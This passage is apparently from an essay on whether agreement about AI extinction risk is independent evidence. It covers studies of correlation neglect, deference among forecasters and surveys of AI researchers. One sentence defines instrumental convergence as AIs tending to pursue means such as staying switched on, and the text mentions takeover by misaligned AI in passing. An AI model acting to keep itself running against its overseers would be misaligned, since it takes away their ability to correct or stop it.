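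The hype theory is harder to dismiss, because a frightening product can still impress investors. Yet soon after Stoller first published his essay, Amodei called for slower development and Altman said that an OpenAI share sale would be "ill-advised". Neither statement is an obvious way to raise a share price. However, Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI #192* that Anthropic's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. Lawyers write investor filings cautiously, but a company that changes its account to suit the audience gives readers a reason to discount each version.

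Regulatory capture is the most plausible of the suggested motives for overstating concern, because it would make business sense. Safety rules with high fixed costs would burden small competitors more than large ones, and the chief executives of the leading American companies did not sign the 2025 call for a ban, which would have stopped their own work. But not everyone in the industry is raising the alarm. Johnston describes insiders who spread the opposite message, which they would have little reason to do if fear of AI were good for everyone in the business.

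Capture also doesn't require anyone to lie. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a plan that Alexander wants to keep open. Under it, the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead over less careful rivals to make it safe. Buterin argues that this amounts to the same thing as open jingoism, because in both cases people who think of themselves as the good guys conclude that they should accelerate. An executive who sincerely believes in the danger can therefore see it as a reason both for the company to grow and for rules that hold back its rivals. Such an executive's statement that AI is dangerous may be honest evidence, but the claim that their own company should be the one to build it deserves much less weight.

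## Do audiences notice when many voices have one source?

Most people encounter AI risk concern secondhand, in news articles and posts that relay what an endorser said. Agreement among such voices persuades even people who know nothing about the subject. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain, in which participants judged informants who agreed to be more accurate and more competent. This inference was weaker when the informants were systematically biased, so people make some allowance for where agreement comes from. Several research groups have tested how much allowance people make when many voices repeat one source.

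### Four economists, or one economist four times

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave 240 American adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. Each article quoted one expert, whose name stood out in blue. One group read four articles that predicted growth, each quoting a different expert, and one that predicted the opposite. A second group also read five articles, but the four predicting growth all quoted the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

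Compared with people who read one article on each side, people who read four experts gave ratings 15 points higher, and people who read one expert quoted four times gave ratings 13 points higher. Most could pick the names they had seen from a list of ten, so they had noticed the repetition. The result was the same among those who made no mistakes on that list.

Yousif and colleagues then ran four variations, each with 240 new people. In the second experiment, people read essays about a Swedish tax proposal by students who lacked the expertise to check their sources' claims. The favourable essays all contained the same six facts, so four of them gave readers no more information than one. In the third, readers named the experts just before giving their rating. In the fourth, readers first said whether they would find several articles more believable if they had separate sources or the same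 source. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred the shared source. The fifth was about whether a bear had appeared on a school campus, and the sources were students at the school.

| What readers judged | Gain from four sources | Gain from one source repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| A Swedish tax, from student essays | 12 | 11 |
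| Japan's economy, after naming the experts | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, only readers who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 | 14 |
| Whether there was a bear | 23 | 4 |

In the four rows about economics, the repeated source gained 1 to 6 points less than separate sources did, so people may discount repetition a little. The first experiment had about 80 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a true gap of up to about 8 points. Goldman's test ignores the agreement of a follower who would agree with the source whether it was right or wrong, but only the readers of the bear story came close to giving the repetition no weight.

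### Double counting for money

Readers of the articles about Japan had no correct answer to aim for and earned nothing for accuracy. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) instead paid people in a laboratory for good estimates of a hidden number, described as the number of items in an imaginary container.

Four computers each produced a separate, imprecise estimate of a number. Participants saw the first computer's estimate directly and received the others through three intermediaries. For 47 participants, the intermediaries passed on the estimates unchanged. For another 47, each intermediary averaged its own computer's estimate with the first computer's and reported the result, so the first estimate influenced all four figures.

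Suppose the first computer's estimate is 100 and the other three are all 60. The best answer is the average of all four, 70. The averaging intermediaries would each report 80, and somebody who averaged 100, 80, 80 and 80 would answer 85. A careful participant would work out that each hidden estimate must be 60, because its average with 100 is 80.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0, for the correct calculation, to 1, for full double counting. The median score was 0.05 among people who received the unchanged estimates and 0.68 among those who received the averages. In the example, a score of 0.68 means answering about 80. People with the averages earned €10.25 on average, compared with €12.92 for the others. Their median score was still 0.65 when the rewards were tripled, and they did not improve over the ten rounds. Economists call this double counting "correlation neglect". When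 Enke and Zimmermann sorted the participants into two types, about 17% were close to the correct calculation and the rest scored about 0.8.

When the researchers reduced the number of estimates to combine, the error disappeared from the median answer. They conclude that people mostly have trouble noticing the overlap and thinking it through when there is a lot to keep track of. They name the news media as a prime example, where people overreact to the "telling and re-telling of stories".

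### When people do discount

Hugo Mercier and Helena Miton reported the opposite result in the same year as Yousif and colleagues. *Social influence and informational independence* (Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, 2020) compares the two designs. Mercier and Miton's participants judged a restaurant from what three friends told them. In one version, a friend called Julia said only that she didn't think it was great. In the other, she added that Peter had told her it was disappointing, and the other friends had also heard from Peter. Participants gave the friends' opinions less weight in the second version.

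Sulik and colleagues point out that a friend who mentions no source has presumably eaten at the restaurant. Participants may therefore have been discounting hearsay, whether or not it all came from one person. That would also explain the bear result, since people know that a witness is more reliable than someone who only heard about it. An economic forecast has no witnesses, so an article quoting an expert doesn't sound like hearsay.

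Mercier and Miton found that people discount a majority whose members share a motive, but not one whose members think alike. A reader who is wary of warnings from AI executives with a financial stake could therefore still miss that many of the researchers who agree with those executives had the same training.

To separate hearsay from overlap, Sulik and colleagues had 200 people predict invented mayoral elections. Participants guessed, saw the predictions of five cartoon townspeople who got all their information from television, and guessed again. A drawing showed which channel each townsperson was watching. Participants moved about as far towards the townspeople when four of the five had watched the same channel as when only two had. The difference was 1% of the distance they could have moved, with a margin of about 5% either way. There was almost nothing to read, so tiredness from long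 articles can't explain the result.

In another experiment, people noticed the overlap, but not nearly enough. *Belief revision in a micro-social network* (Fränken, Theodoropoulos and colleagues, 2020) analysed 74 people who played a consultant choosing between two political candidates. Each participant set a first estimate on a scale from 1 to 99, where 50 was neutral, and then saw the ratings of three local voters. Two voters strongly favoured one candidate, at 86, and the third was almost neutral, at 53. These ratings never changed, but the voters were described as having judged separately, attended the same meeting, or formed their views in turn, each learning from the one before.

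Participants changed their minds about half as much when the voters' views were connected, as measured by combined changes in participants' estimates and certainty. Three other measures showed little or no reliable difference. When the voters judged separately, the average estimate moved from 50 to 67, close to the calculated answer of 69. When the voters formed their views in turn, the third voter's rating already reflected everything the other two knew. Participants should therefore have relied on that rating alone and ended at 53, but their average was 65.

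Games with several real players have produced similar results. In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024), participants had to work out which of two planets they were on from the colour of the fish they caught and from two other players' guesses. Some knew exactly who could see whose guesses, but most still treated the guesses as if each player had judged alone.

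The number of repetitions matters too. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed 132 people up to ten invented social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, each from a different news outlet. After four posts, people who had seen the same expert cited each time were about as confident as people who had seen four different experts. With more posts, confidence kept rising among people who saw new experts but stayed level among those who saw the same one. The same thing happened with 146 people who read posts against the crops. Yousif and colleagues stopped at four articles, which may be too few for the repetition to become obvious.

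People also differ in how they respond to shared and separate sources. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, Alister and colleagues (2025) had 78 American adults each judge 60 real-world claims from invented posts. Almost everyone moved towards the majority view. Connor Desai and colleagues report that separate sources were slightly more persuasive than a shared one, but only 23% of participants consistently preferred them.

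### Is repeated citation a sign of quality?

Yousif and colleagues defend their participants. A journalist who quotes an economist has presumably decided that the economist is worth quoting. If four journalists separately decide this about the same economist, their choices are evidence that the economist is good, much as the neighbours in Coady's weather example provide evidence about the forecaster.

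The defence can justify part of the effect. Suppose a reader has no idea whether an economy will grow, and thinks an economist is equally likely to be good, meaning right 80% of the time, or poor, meaning right half the time. A careful journalist who looks into an economist's record quotes a good one 60% of the time and a poor one 20% of the time. One article quoting a forecast of growth then raises the probability of growth to 73%. If four careful journalists each look into the same economist and all quote the forecast, the probability reaches 80%. More articles quoting that economist can't raise it further, because even a good economist is wrong one time in five. If the four journalists quote four different economists who judged separately, the probability reaches 98%.

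In this example, readers should give the repetition 7 points and new economists 25. Readers of the articles about Japan gave the repetition 13 points and new economists 15.

Some people do reason in the way the defence describes. Connor Desai and colleagues note that participants in earlier studies often wrote that an expert must be especially credible because so many articles mentioned the same name. But the television experiment counts against this as a general explanation. Sulik and colleagues told some participants that the townspeople had chosen their most trusted channel and others that the channels were random. If people credited a shared source because others had chosen it with care, they should have given the random channels less weight, but they gave them the same weight.

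Sources that influence one another can also deserve more trust if they discuss the question together. Richardson and Keil, in *Does informational independence always matter?*, found that children expect a small group that discusses a question to be more accurate than ten times as many people who answer separately. The children may be right where discussion exposes mistakes, but four articles quoting one economist involve no such discussion.

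### The same few names in many articles

None of these experiments used an open letter about AI. The articles about Japan are the closest match, because in both cases journalists report expert forecasts that readers can't check. Suppose somebody reads ten articles warning of extinction, and seven rely on Hinton or Bengio. The experiments suggest that this reader's confidence will rise over the first few articles almost as if each had a new source. It may level off later if the repetition becomes obvious, but repetition is harder to notice when headlines say only "experts warn". The overlap is even harder to see in a signed statement, which lists the signers without showing who persuaded whom.

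Yousif and colleagues' readers listed the names just before giving their ratings and still counted the repetition, so noticing the names probably won't be enough. Enke and Zimmermann's smaller problem suggests a better method: putting the articles aside, writing each original speaker's name once, and judging from that short list. Noting what each speaker saw or worked out also helps. According to Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”*, Connor Desai's team found that the illusion shrinks when people learn how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions. For AI, the list might show one person who ran a test, another who built the method behind the system, and several who read about both.

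Journalists' decisions to quote Hinton add only a little evidence that he is right about extinction. A reporter may quote him because he has a Nobel Prize, because he is easy to reach, or because last week's article quoted him, and all of these would be about as likely if he were wrong. Likewise, ten articles that quote LeCun saying he isn't worried contain one person's opinion.

Fränken and colleagues' participants double counted the connected voters, but they still gave other people's views too little weight overall. They ended up about as certain as if they had seen 47 test results, when by the calculation it should have been 166. Someone who already gives experts' views little weight may therefore be relying on them too little, even after reading the same name ten times.

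## Are p(doom) estimates counted twice in effective altruist and rationalist circles?

A p(doom) is usually given as a bare number that doesn't show whose opinions went into it, so readers can't cross out repeats as they can when ten articles quote the same expert. Many of the best-known estimates come from two overlapping communities, effective altruists and rationalists. Many effective altruists think that reducing AI risk is among the best ways to do good. Rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's essays and the website LessWrong, try to reason more accurately and correct their own biases. Members of both communities discuss AI risk on public forums, where they have worried for years that they are copying one another.

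### Three honest answers to one question

People in these circles distinguish between two kinds of opinion. An independent impression is the view a person would hold if they set aside what others conclude. An all-things-considered view also gives weight to those conclusions.

Suppose Ines's model of how AI might cause a catastrophe gives a probability of 60%. She thinks the model has an even chance of being sound and would say 10% if it weren't, so her independent impression is 35%. A colleague whose judgement she trusts as much as her own says 15%. She averages the two and gets an all-things-considered view of 25%. If somebody asks for her p(doom), she could honestly answer 60%, 35% or 25%. A listener who wants to combine her opinion with other people's needs the 35%. The 60% leaves out her doubts about the model, and the 25% already includes her colleague's estimate, which the listener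 may also hear from the colleague.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) argues that people should nearly always believe their all-things-considered view, the one they reach after taking other people's opinions into account. Greg Lewis, an effective altruist who was then studying biological risks, holds that a person's own opinion deserves no more weight than that of any one equally able person. He admits that this can distort a group's view, because people end up averaging opinions that are already averages. His remedy is for people to publish their independent impression, which leaves out other people's opinions, and keep the all-things-considered view mostly for private use.

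Clarke (2022) explains, in a discussion under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that independent impressions may draw on anybody's arguments. A person defers when they rely on somebody's trustworthiness without engaging with the arguments. Two people who read the same report can therefore form independent impressions that share its mistakes, and by Barnett's test of predictability the second impression may add little to the first.

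### How one estimate gets two thirds of the weight

Suppose Maya publishes a p(doom) of 40%. Noah and Priya have each separately arrived at 10%. Both respect Maya, so each averages her figure with their own and publishes 25%. Omar, who has no view of his own, averages the three published figures and gets 30%.

| | Independent impression | Published estimate | Maya's share of the published estimate |
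|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 40% | 40% | All |
| Noah | 10% | 25% | Half |
| Priya | 10% | 25% | Half |
| Omar | None | 30% | Two thirds |

Omar thinks he has given Maya a third of the weight. But her estimate makes up all of her own figure and half of Noah's and Priya's, so its real weight is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) ÷ 3 = 2/3

If Noah and Priya had published their impressions, Omar would have arrived at 20%. Their averaging also hides the fact that two of the three people who studied the question put the risk at 10%, a quarter of Maya's figure, since nobody's published estimate is below 25%. A newcomer who averages all four estimates gets 30% again and may take Omar's for a fourth opinion. If Omar had known that Noah and Priya each gave Maya's figure half the weight, he could have worked out their impressions and corrected the error, but people who quote a p(doom) seldom publish the weight they gave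 to other people's estimates.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use "persuasion bias" to mean people's failure to allow for repetition in what they hear. They show that this bias makes a person's influence on a group depend on their connections as well as their accuracy.

*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) tested the theory on groups of four people. Each member received an imprecise private estimate of a hidden number, then exchanged estimates with the others over 16 rounds. When everybody sent and received the same number of messages, the theory predicted that each starting estimate would have 25% of the weight in the group's final answer. In a lopsided network, it predicted weights of 38%, 36%, 19% and 7%. The groups' answers moved towards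 these predictions and came close to them with practice.

In the lopsided network, two of the players each sent their estimates to two others, but one had nearly twice the influence of the other (36% against 19%) because that player sent estimates to the person everyone else listened to. Similarly, a little-known researcher whom a famous one trusts may affect a community's p(doom) more than somebody with a larger audience.

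Individuals can still gain by deferring. One commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes simulating a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn, each combining the crowd's average so far with their own observation. Individual guesses were most accurate when each was about 78% crowd average, but heavier deference made the crowd's average approach the true weight more slowly. People who want to be right therefore have a reason to defer more than is good for those who later rely on the crowd.

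### Which estimates contain other estimates?

Clarke suspected that people were double-counting timelines, the forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. To him, everyone seemed to be treating everyone else's timelines as independent impressions, when all of them might come from the same ten or so people. He asked people to say whom they were deferring to, and suspected that people discussing p(doom) should do the same.

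Clarke's *Deference on AI timelines survey results* covers 91 forum users who answered in October 2022. Asked whom they deferred to, they most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report forecasting AI from the computing power of biological systems. Clarke was surprised that so many claimed a view of their own, and wondered whether people with such views had been keener to respond. The respondents were also volunteers who had just read a plea to be open about deference. One commenter admitted that even opinions they thought of as their own came largely from estimates by Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo.

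Epoch, an AI research group, is in much the same position as Omar with one of its published forecasts. A comment on the survey points out that Epoch had also weighted other people's timelines. Compared with the respondents, it gave more weight to Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and less to Cotra. If the forecasters at Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken Cotra's report into account, Epoch counted part of it twice.

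P(doom) estimates are likely counted twice in these circles, though nobody has measured by how much. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, mentions that he could form an estimate by putting his own numbers into Cotra's model and then adding further uncertainty. *How can we respond to info cascades*, a LessWrong question from somebody working on AI forecasts at Metaculus, raises the concern that new forecasters rely too much on the crowd's current opinion. One reply recommends asking forecasters for their impressions, either alone or alongside their overall beliefs. Another cites a model in which people who say yes win or lose only if enough others also say yes. Someone with an unpopular signal can then speak early at little risk, much like a signer of Tegmark's conditional pledge.

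Training also connects people. Sempere took part in a summer camp that the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, ran until 2019. He quotes a co-founder who left the organisation and accused it of trying, usually in secret, to frighten participants about AI and recruit them for work like MIRI's. An instructor at the camp told Sempere that the camp had since separated from the organisation and tried to correct such problems. These accounts don't show how the training affected anyone's p(doom). Sempere puts the chance of doom by 2070 at about 10%, and his experience of the camp made him trust high estimates less.

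People who get a belief through a chain of others can still be right. Another participant in Clarke's discussion recalls more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. They believed it because smart people they trusted did, and a couple of those trusted people had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind. AI reached the milestone about a year later. The dozen people's agreement added almost no evidence beyond Hassabis's own forecast, but he was well placed to know.

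### The dispute over Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, responded that June with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He worried that people were adopting Yudkowsky's view, either by deferring to him directly or through "deference cascades", in which they defer to others who have deferred. His evidence for such cascades was a general impression and some anecdotes.

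Garfinkel listed earlier predictions by Yudkowsky that had failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel said that he had chosen unflattering examples. He concluded that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. He estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

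Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that people who break new ground will always have a mixed record. He also thought that scoring people on past predictions would make the copying worse, because someone who publishes an average of other people's views will seem more sensible than someone who publishes bold impressions and makes conspicuous mistakes. Readers who trust the better scorer are then deferring to someone who defers to others. Ngo preferred to use deference to decide which ideas to take seriously, since exact probabilities seldom change what anyone should do.

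Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, disagreed. If Yudkowsky is 99.99% sure of doom from AI, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000, so anyone who adopts his figure should nearly abandon that work. At 50%, the work loses only half its value. Others in the discussion doubted that 99.99% was Yudkowsky's all-things-considered view. They thought that figure would require assuming his claims were never too pessimistic, and one guessed that his real figure was around 95%, which would leave one world in 20. Mistaking one kind of estimate for the other would therefore change the value of the pandemic work 500-fold.

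Garfinkel later wrote that his post had not adequately supported its main claim about how much to defer, and that he should have explained how he found his examples. He still believed that deference to Yudkowsky had a large influence, citing the strong reaction to the 2022 essay, which contained no significant new arguments. The reaction shows that people cared what Yudkowsky thought, but the essay may have moved or angered some of them without changing their estimates.

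The critics of deference have also influenced one another. In 2017 Lewis thanked Garfinkel, among others, for helpful discussion, so their criticisms are not entirely independent.

### Who works on the case against?

Even if everyone published an honest impression, the arguments behind those impressions could be one-sided. In Sempere's view, a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments for AI risk concern, and no community has put as much effort into finding arguments against it. One of his fellow forecasters compares this with Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so a fair-minded reader may find the defence more impressive whether or not Christianity is true. Likewise, people who find the case for AI risk absurd seldom stay long enough to work out their objections.

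Sempere adds that some advocates find that each newcomer rejects their theory for a different reason, so they have to persuade people one at a time. Suppose ten newcomers each raise a different objection, and any one of these would refute the argument if it were right. Advocates answer each objection well enough to leave it only a 10% chance of being right, so each newcomer leaves 90% confident in the argument. If the objections are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Somebody who listened to all ten conversations should therefore be much less convinced than any of the newcomers.

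This reasoning doesn't show that the case for AI risk concern is wrong. The same forecaster recalls similar collections of arguments for evolution and against creationism, where the side with the better-organised arguments was right. The imbalance may also be shrinking, because investors in AI companies now have a strong motive to pay for the best possible rebuttal. For now, advocates' ability to answer every common objection is weaker evidence than it seems.

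Sempere also suspects social pressure, because people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of AI risk. He believes leaders there treat high estimates as a sign of rationality, which could explain the increases. But newcomers may also learn something from the people who build AI systems, and people who are already growing more worried have a reason to move there.

### What 59 leaders said in February 2026

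The most recent collective estimate comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Before the 2026 summit, its organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

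The median shows that people who lead this work commonly think the risk is large, and that this view is not confined to Yudkowsky's admirers. It is much weaker evidence of what capable people in general would conclude, because few people who thought the risk negligible would have been invited. The organisers acknowledged this selection. One critic thought the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another named five schools of thought outside the summit's core group, and an attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented.

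The 25% isn't strictly a p(doom) either, because the question didn't mention AI. One respondent's probability came mostly from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Others did not count a future as disempowerment if AIs ran it according to human values.

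The organisers also did not ask for independent impressions, so the respondents may have factored in one another's views. If each of them had moved halfway from their own impression to a well-known estimate of 40%, the published median of 25% would correspond to a median impression of only 10%.

The spread of answers limits how much of this copying could have happened. Somebody who moves halfway to 40% can't end up below 20%, but a quarter of the respondents answered about 14% or less. Those people could have given the 40% estimate at most about 35% weight, and anyone who answered 5% could have given it at most an eighth. Smaller groups may still have copied different leaders, which was another of Clarke's worries. Copied timelines would probably have had little effect on the risk estimates. Respondents who expected advanced AI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak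 (−0.25) and accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

Influence may have had more effect on the answers about priorities. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power. A critic objected that influential members of the community had promoted this priority in memos on the summit's reading list. An organiser agreed that some people had read the memos before answering, but thought that many had answered first and that the effect was small.

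On other matters the respondents disagreed openly. Those who expected AI that could do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. In their memos, attendees disagreed about how well efforts to make AI safe were going and whether handing safety research to AI systems was a strategy or only a hope.

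Estimates from the wider community differ even more. Yudkowsky is almost certain of doom, while Sempere says 10% and once met somebody at an effective altruist event who said 96%. Community members would not differ this much if they simply copied one another's numbers, but they could still be relying on the same few arguments and disagreeing about how far to trust them. Counting endorsers leaves out this range. The count could include Garfinkel alongside Yudkowsky because Garfinkel calls his own estimate of a few per cent "extremely high", even though he thinks many people in these circles are more frightened than they need to be.

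## What do anonymous surveys of AI researchers add?

The 59 leaders at the summit were there largely because they already took such dangers seriously. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, instead invites every author it can reach from the field's leading publications to answer its surveys, and reports their answers anonymously. In 2024 it questioned 1,580 of them for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the survey that Alexander cited. Over half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. How much that adds depends on who answered, exactly what they were asked, and how independently they had formed their opinions.

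### What privacy removes and what it leaves

People have little reason to hide or exaggerate their views in an anonymous survey. The employee who was afraid to sign Tegmark's statement could have reported a 30% risk without their employer knowing, and a doubter whose colleagues were worried could have reported zero. Respondents also can't see one another's answers, so a cascade can't start inside the survey.

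Anonymous respondents have still read the same essays and watched the same products appear. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in summer 2022 and again in October 2023, and ChatGPT came out in between. In the 2023 results, which Korzekwa and colleagues published in a journal, researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Thousands of people revised their forecasts in the same direction because they had all seen the same thing happen. That event was real evidence, but each revision adds only one more interpretation of it.

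Opinions about catastrophe moved much less. The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Between the last two rounds, Hinton left Google to warn the public and hundreds of prominent people signed the extinction statement. The median should have risen by October 2023 if ordinary researchers were following famous names, so the unchanged figure suggests that this level of concern doesn't depend on the public campaign.

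Researchers answering anonymously could still have been copying an older figure. The 2016 survey led to one of the most discussed scientific papers of 2017, so some later respondents may have remembered its 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, for which AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. A smaller share of them had probably seen the earlier surveys, and their answers were similar to those in earlier rounds.

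The 2024 result does not by itself show that researchers became more worried, because that would take a comparison of answers to the same question. The result looks like a jump compared with a median of 5%, which means that half of the respondents answered 5% or less, but in 2023 the share giving at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.

### How the wording moves the answer

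In 2023 AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways. Nearly everyone got the last question in the table, and each person also got one of the first three, chosen at random.

| What respondents estimated | Median |
|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 10% |
| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
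| The chance that the outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so nobody could consistently rate extinction from loss of control as more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Respondents received versions of the question at random, so the groups should have held similar opinions, and the wording must account for most of the difference in their answers. Naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to picture. Many people also answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can double a median.

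AI Impacts reasons that the total risk must be at least as large as any part of it, so the median researcher puts the total at 5% or more. By the same reasoning, the answers to the question about control imply a total of 10% or more, but researchers gave a lower figure when asked about the total. The survey is better evidence for "several per cent" than for any single figure.

A larger sample wouldn't average out the effect of wording, because everyone who gets a question gets the same wording. With 1,321 answers to the first question, chance differences in who responded would rarely shift a share near one half by more than 3 percentage points. Changing the wording shifted the share giving at least 10% by 13 points.

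As a group, the same respondents gave inconsistent forecasts about tasks and jobs. Korzekwa and colleagues found that they gave only a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years after they expected machines to be better than people at every task. Machines that outdo people at every task could presumably do every job.

A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, discussed in the FAQ, found an even larger effect. One group of people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that somebody who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to give a whole-number percentage would type 0 or 1, and that nobody seems to have replicated the finding. This is a fair answer to the suspicion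 that people who say 5% believe the risk is tiny and round up, but a weaker answer to the suspicion that many people had no figure in mind until they were asked.

Surveys give a different picture when they ask researchers about their worries instead of probabilities. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account on the website of Responsible AI UK, a British research programme, answers "our survey suggests not".

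Both surveys can be right. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and is almost certain that AI will spread misinformation may well name misinformation first. The open question shows what comes to mind unprompted, while the AI Impacts questions show what people say when asked about the subject. A count of endorsers based on the open question would be much lower than one based on the AI Impacts questions, even if both surveyed the same researchers.

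### Who chooses to answer

Privacy also doesn't correct for who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of attendees at a Harvard University event, who answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' first one. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60% and their mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The attendees chose to come, which probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it. They had also seen two more years of AI progress, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered a version that specified "unimpeded" AI development.

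AI Impacts tries to avoid attracting only people who care about the subject. In 2023 it wrote individually to around 20,000 authors, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", offered payment and sent reminders. About 15% answered, which is low, though the FAQ cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which those sent to lists of this size typically got about 10%. By its account, the UCL survey got 4%.

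Suppose that researchers who would give extinction at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to respond to a survey as other researchers. If half of the respondents gave at least 10%, the true share across the field would be a quarter. If the worried researchers were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be a third. Either correction would be large, but would still leave thousands of worried researchers.

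An effect that large seems unlikely. Most recipients didn't know that the survey would mention extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but many of them had probably gone before extinction came up on the third page. About 95% of those who began reached the end. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped an extinction question were all among the least worried, the true median would still be 5%, the answer now at about the 45th percentile.

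Some people did decline to take part because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some included an instruction to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything will one day exist. The first three questions in the table contain no such instruction, so this objection applies less to them. But refusals like his would inflate the result, because skeptics who distrust the questions aren't counted.

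In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined its survey to explain why, and 12 did, out of tens of thousands. Two gave reasons related to their opinions: one disliked advocacy for slowing AI, and the other thought long-term risks were drawing attention away from systemic problems. This shows that some people declined because of their opinions, but 12 answers are too few to estimate how many.

Differences in response rates between groups seem to matter less. Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who were undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower response rate would make the field look slightly less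 worried than it is.

The best check on whether activists are skewing the results uses respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who said "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a cause, so activists probably aren't producing the median. Activists could still affect the share of people giving 10% or more.

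The survey results are strong evidence against the old reply that no real experts shared the worry, because surveys directly measure what researchers think. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Respondents who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines are the hardest to accuse of bias, but their answers are also the least informative about the risk. These respondents would probably have given a similar number whether or not such machines are dangerous, so their answers have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

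### Do people worry more once they know the arguments?

Answers from people who have thought hard about the question should count for more. In the 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 111 AI experts reported how well they knew the ideas that AI safety researchers use. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas, although 78% of the 111 agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

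This result would look the same if concern came first and led people to read about AI safety. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers have a vague worry about AI. Half of them read about AI safety, as do 100 of the 800 others, and nobody changes their mind. Half of the readers are then worried, compared with an eighth of the non-readers. People who share the concern naturally read the result instead as a sign that informed people see the danger, which would make the skeptics' disagreement count for less, because many of them are rejecting a case they don't know.

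A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Researchers could separate them by giving the arguments to a randomly chosen half of a group, or by questioning the same people over several years. But neither design would measure how easily the same readers would have accepted a bad argument, which Goldman's ratio requires.

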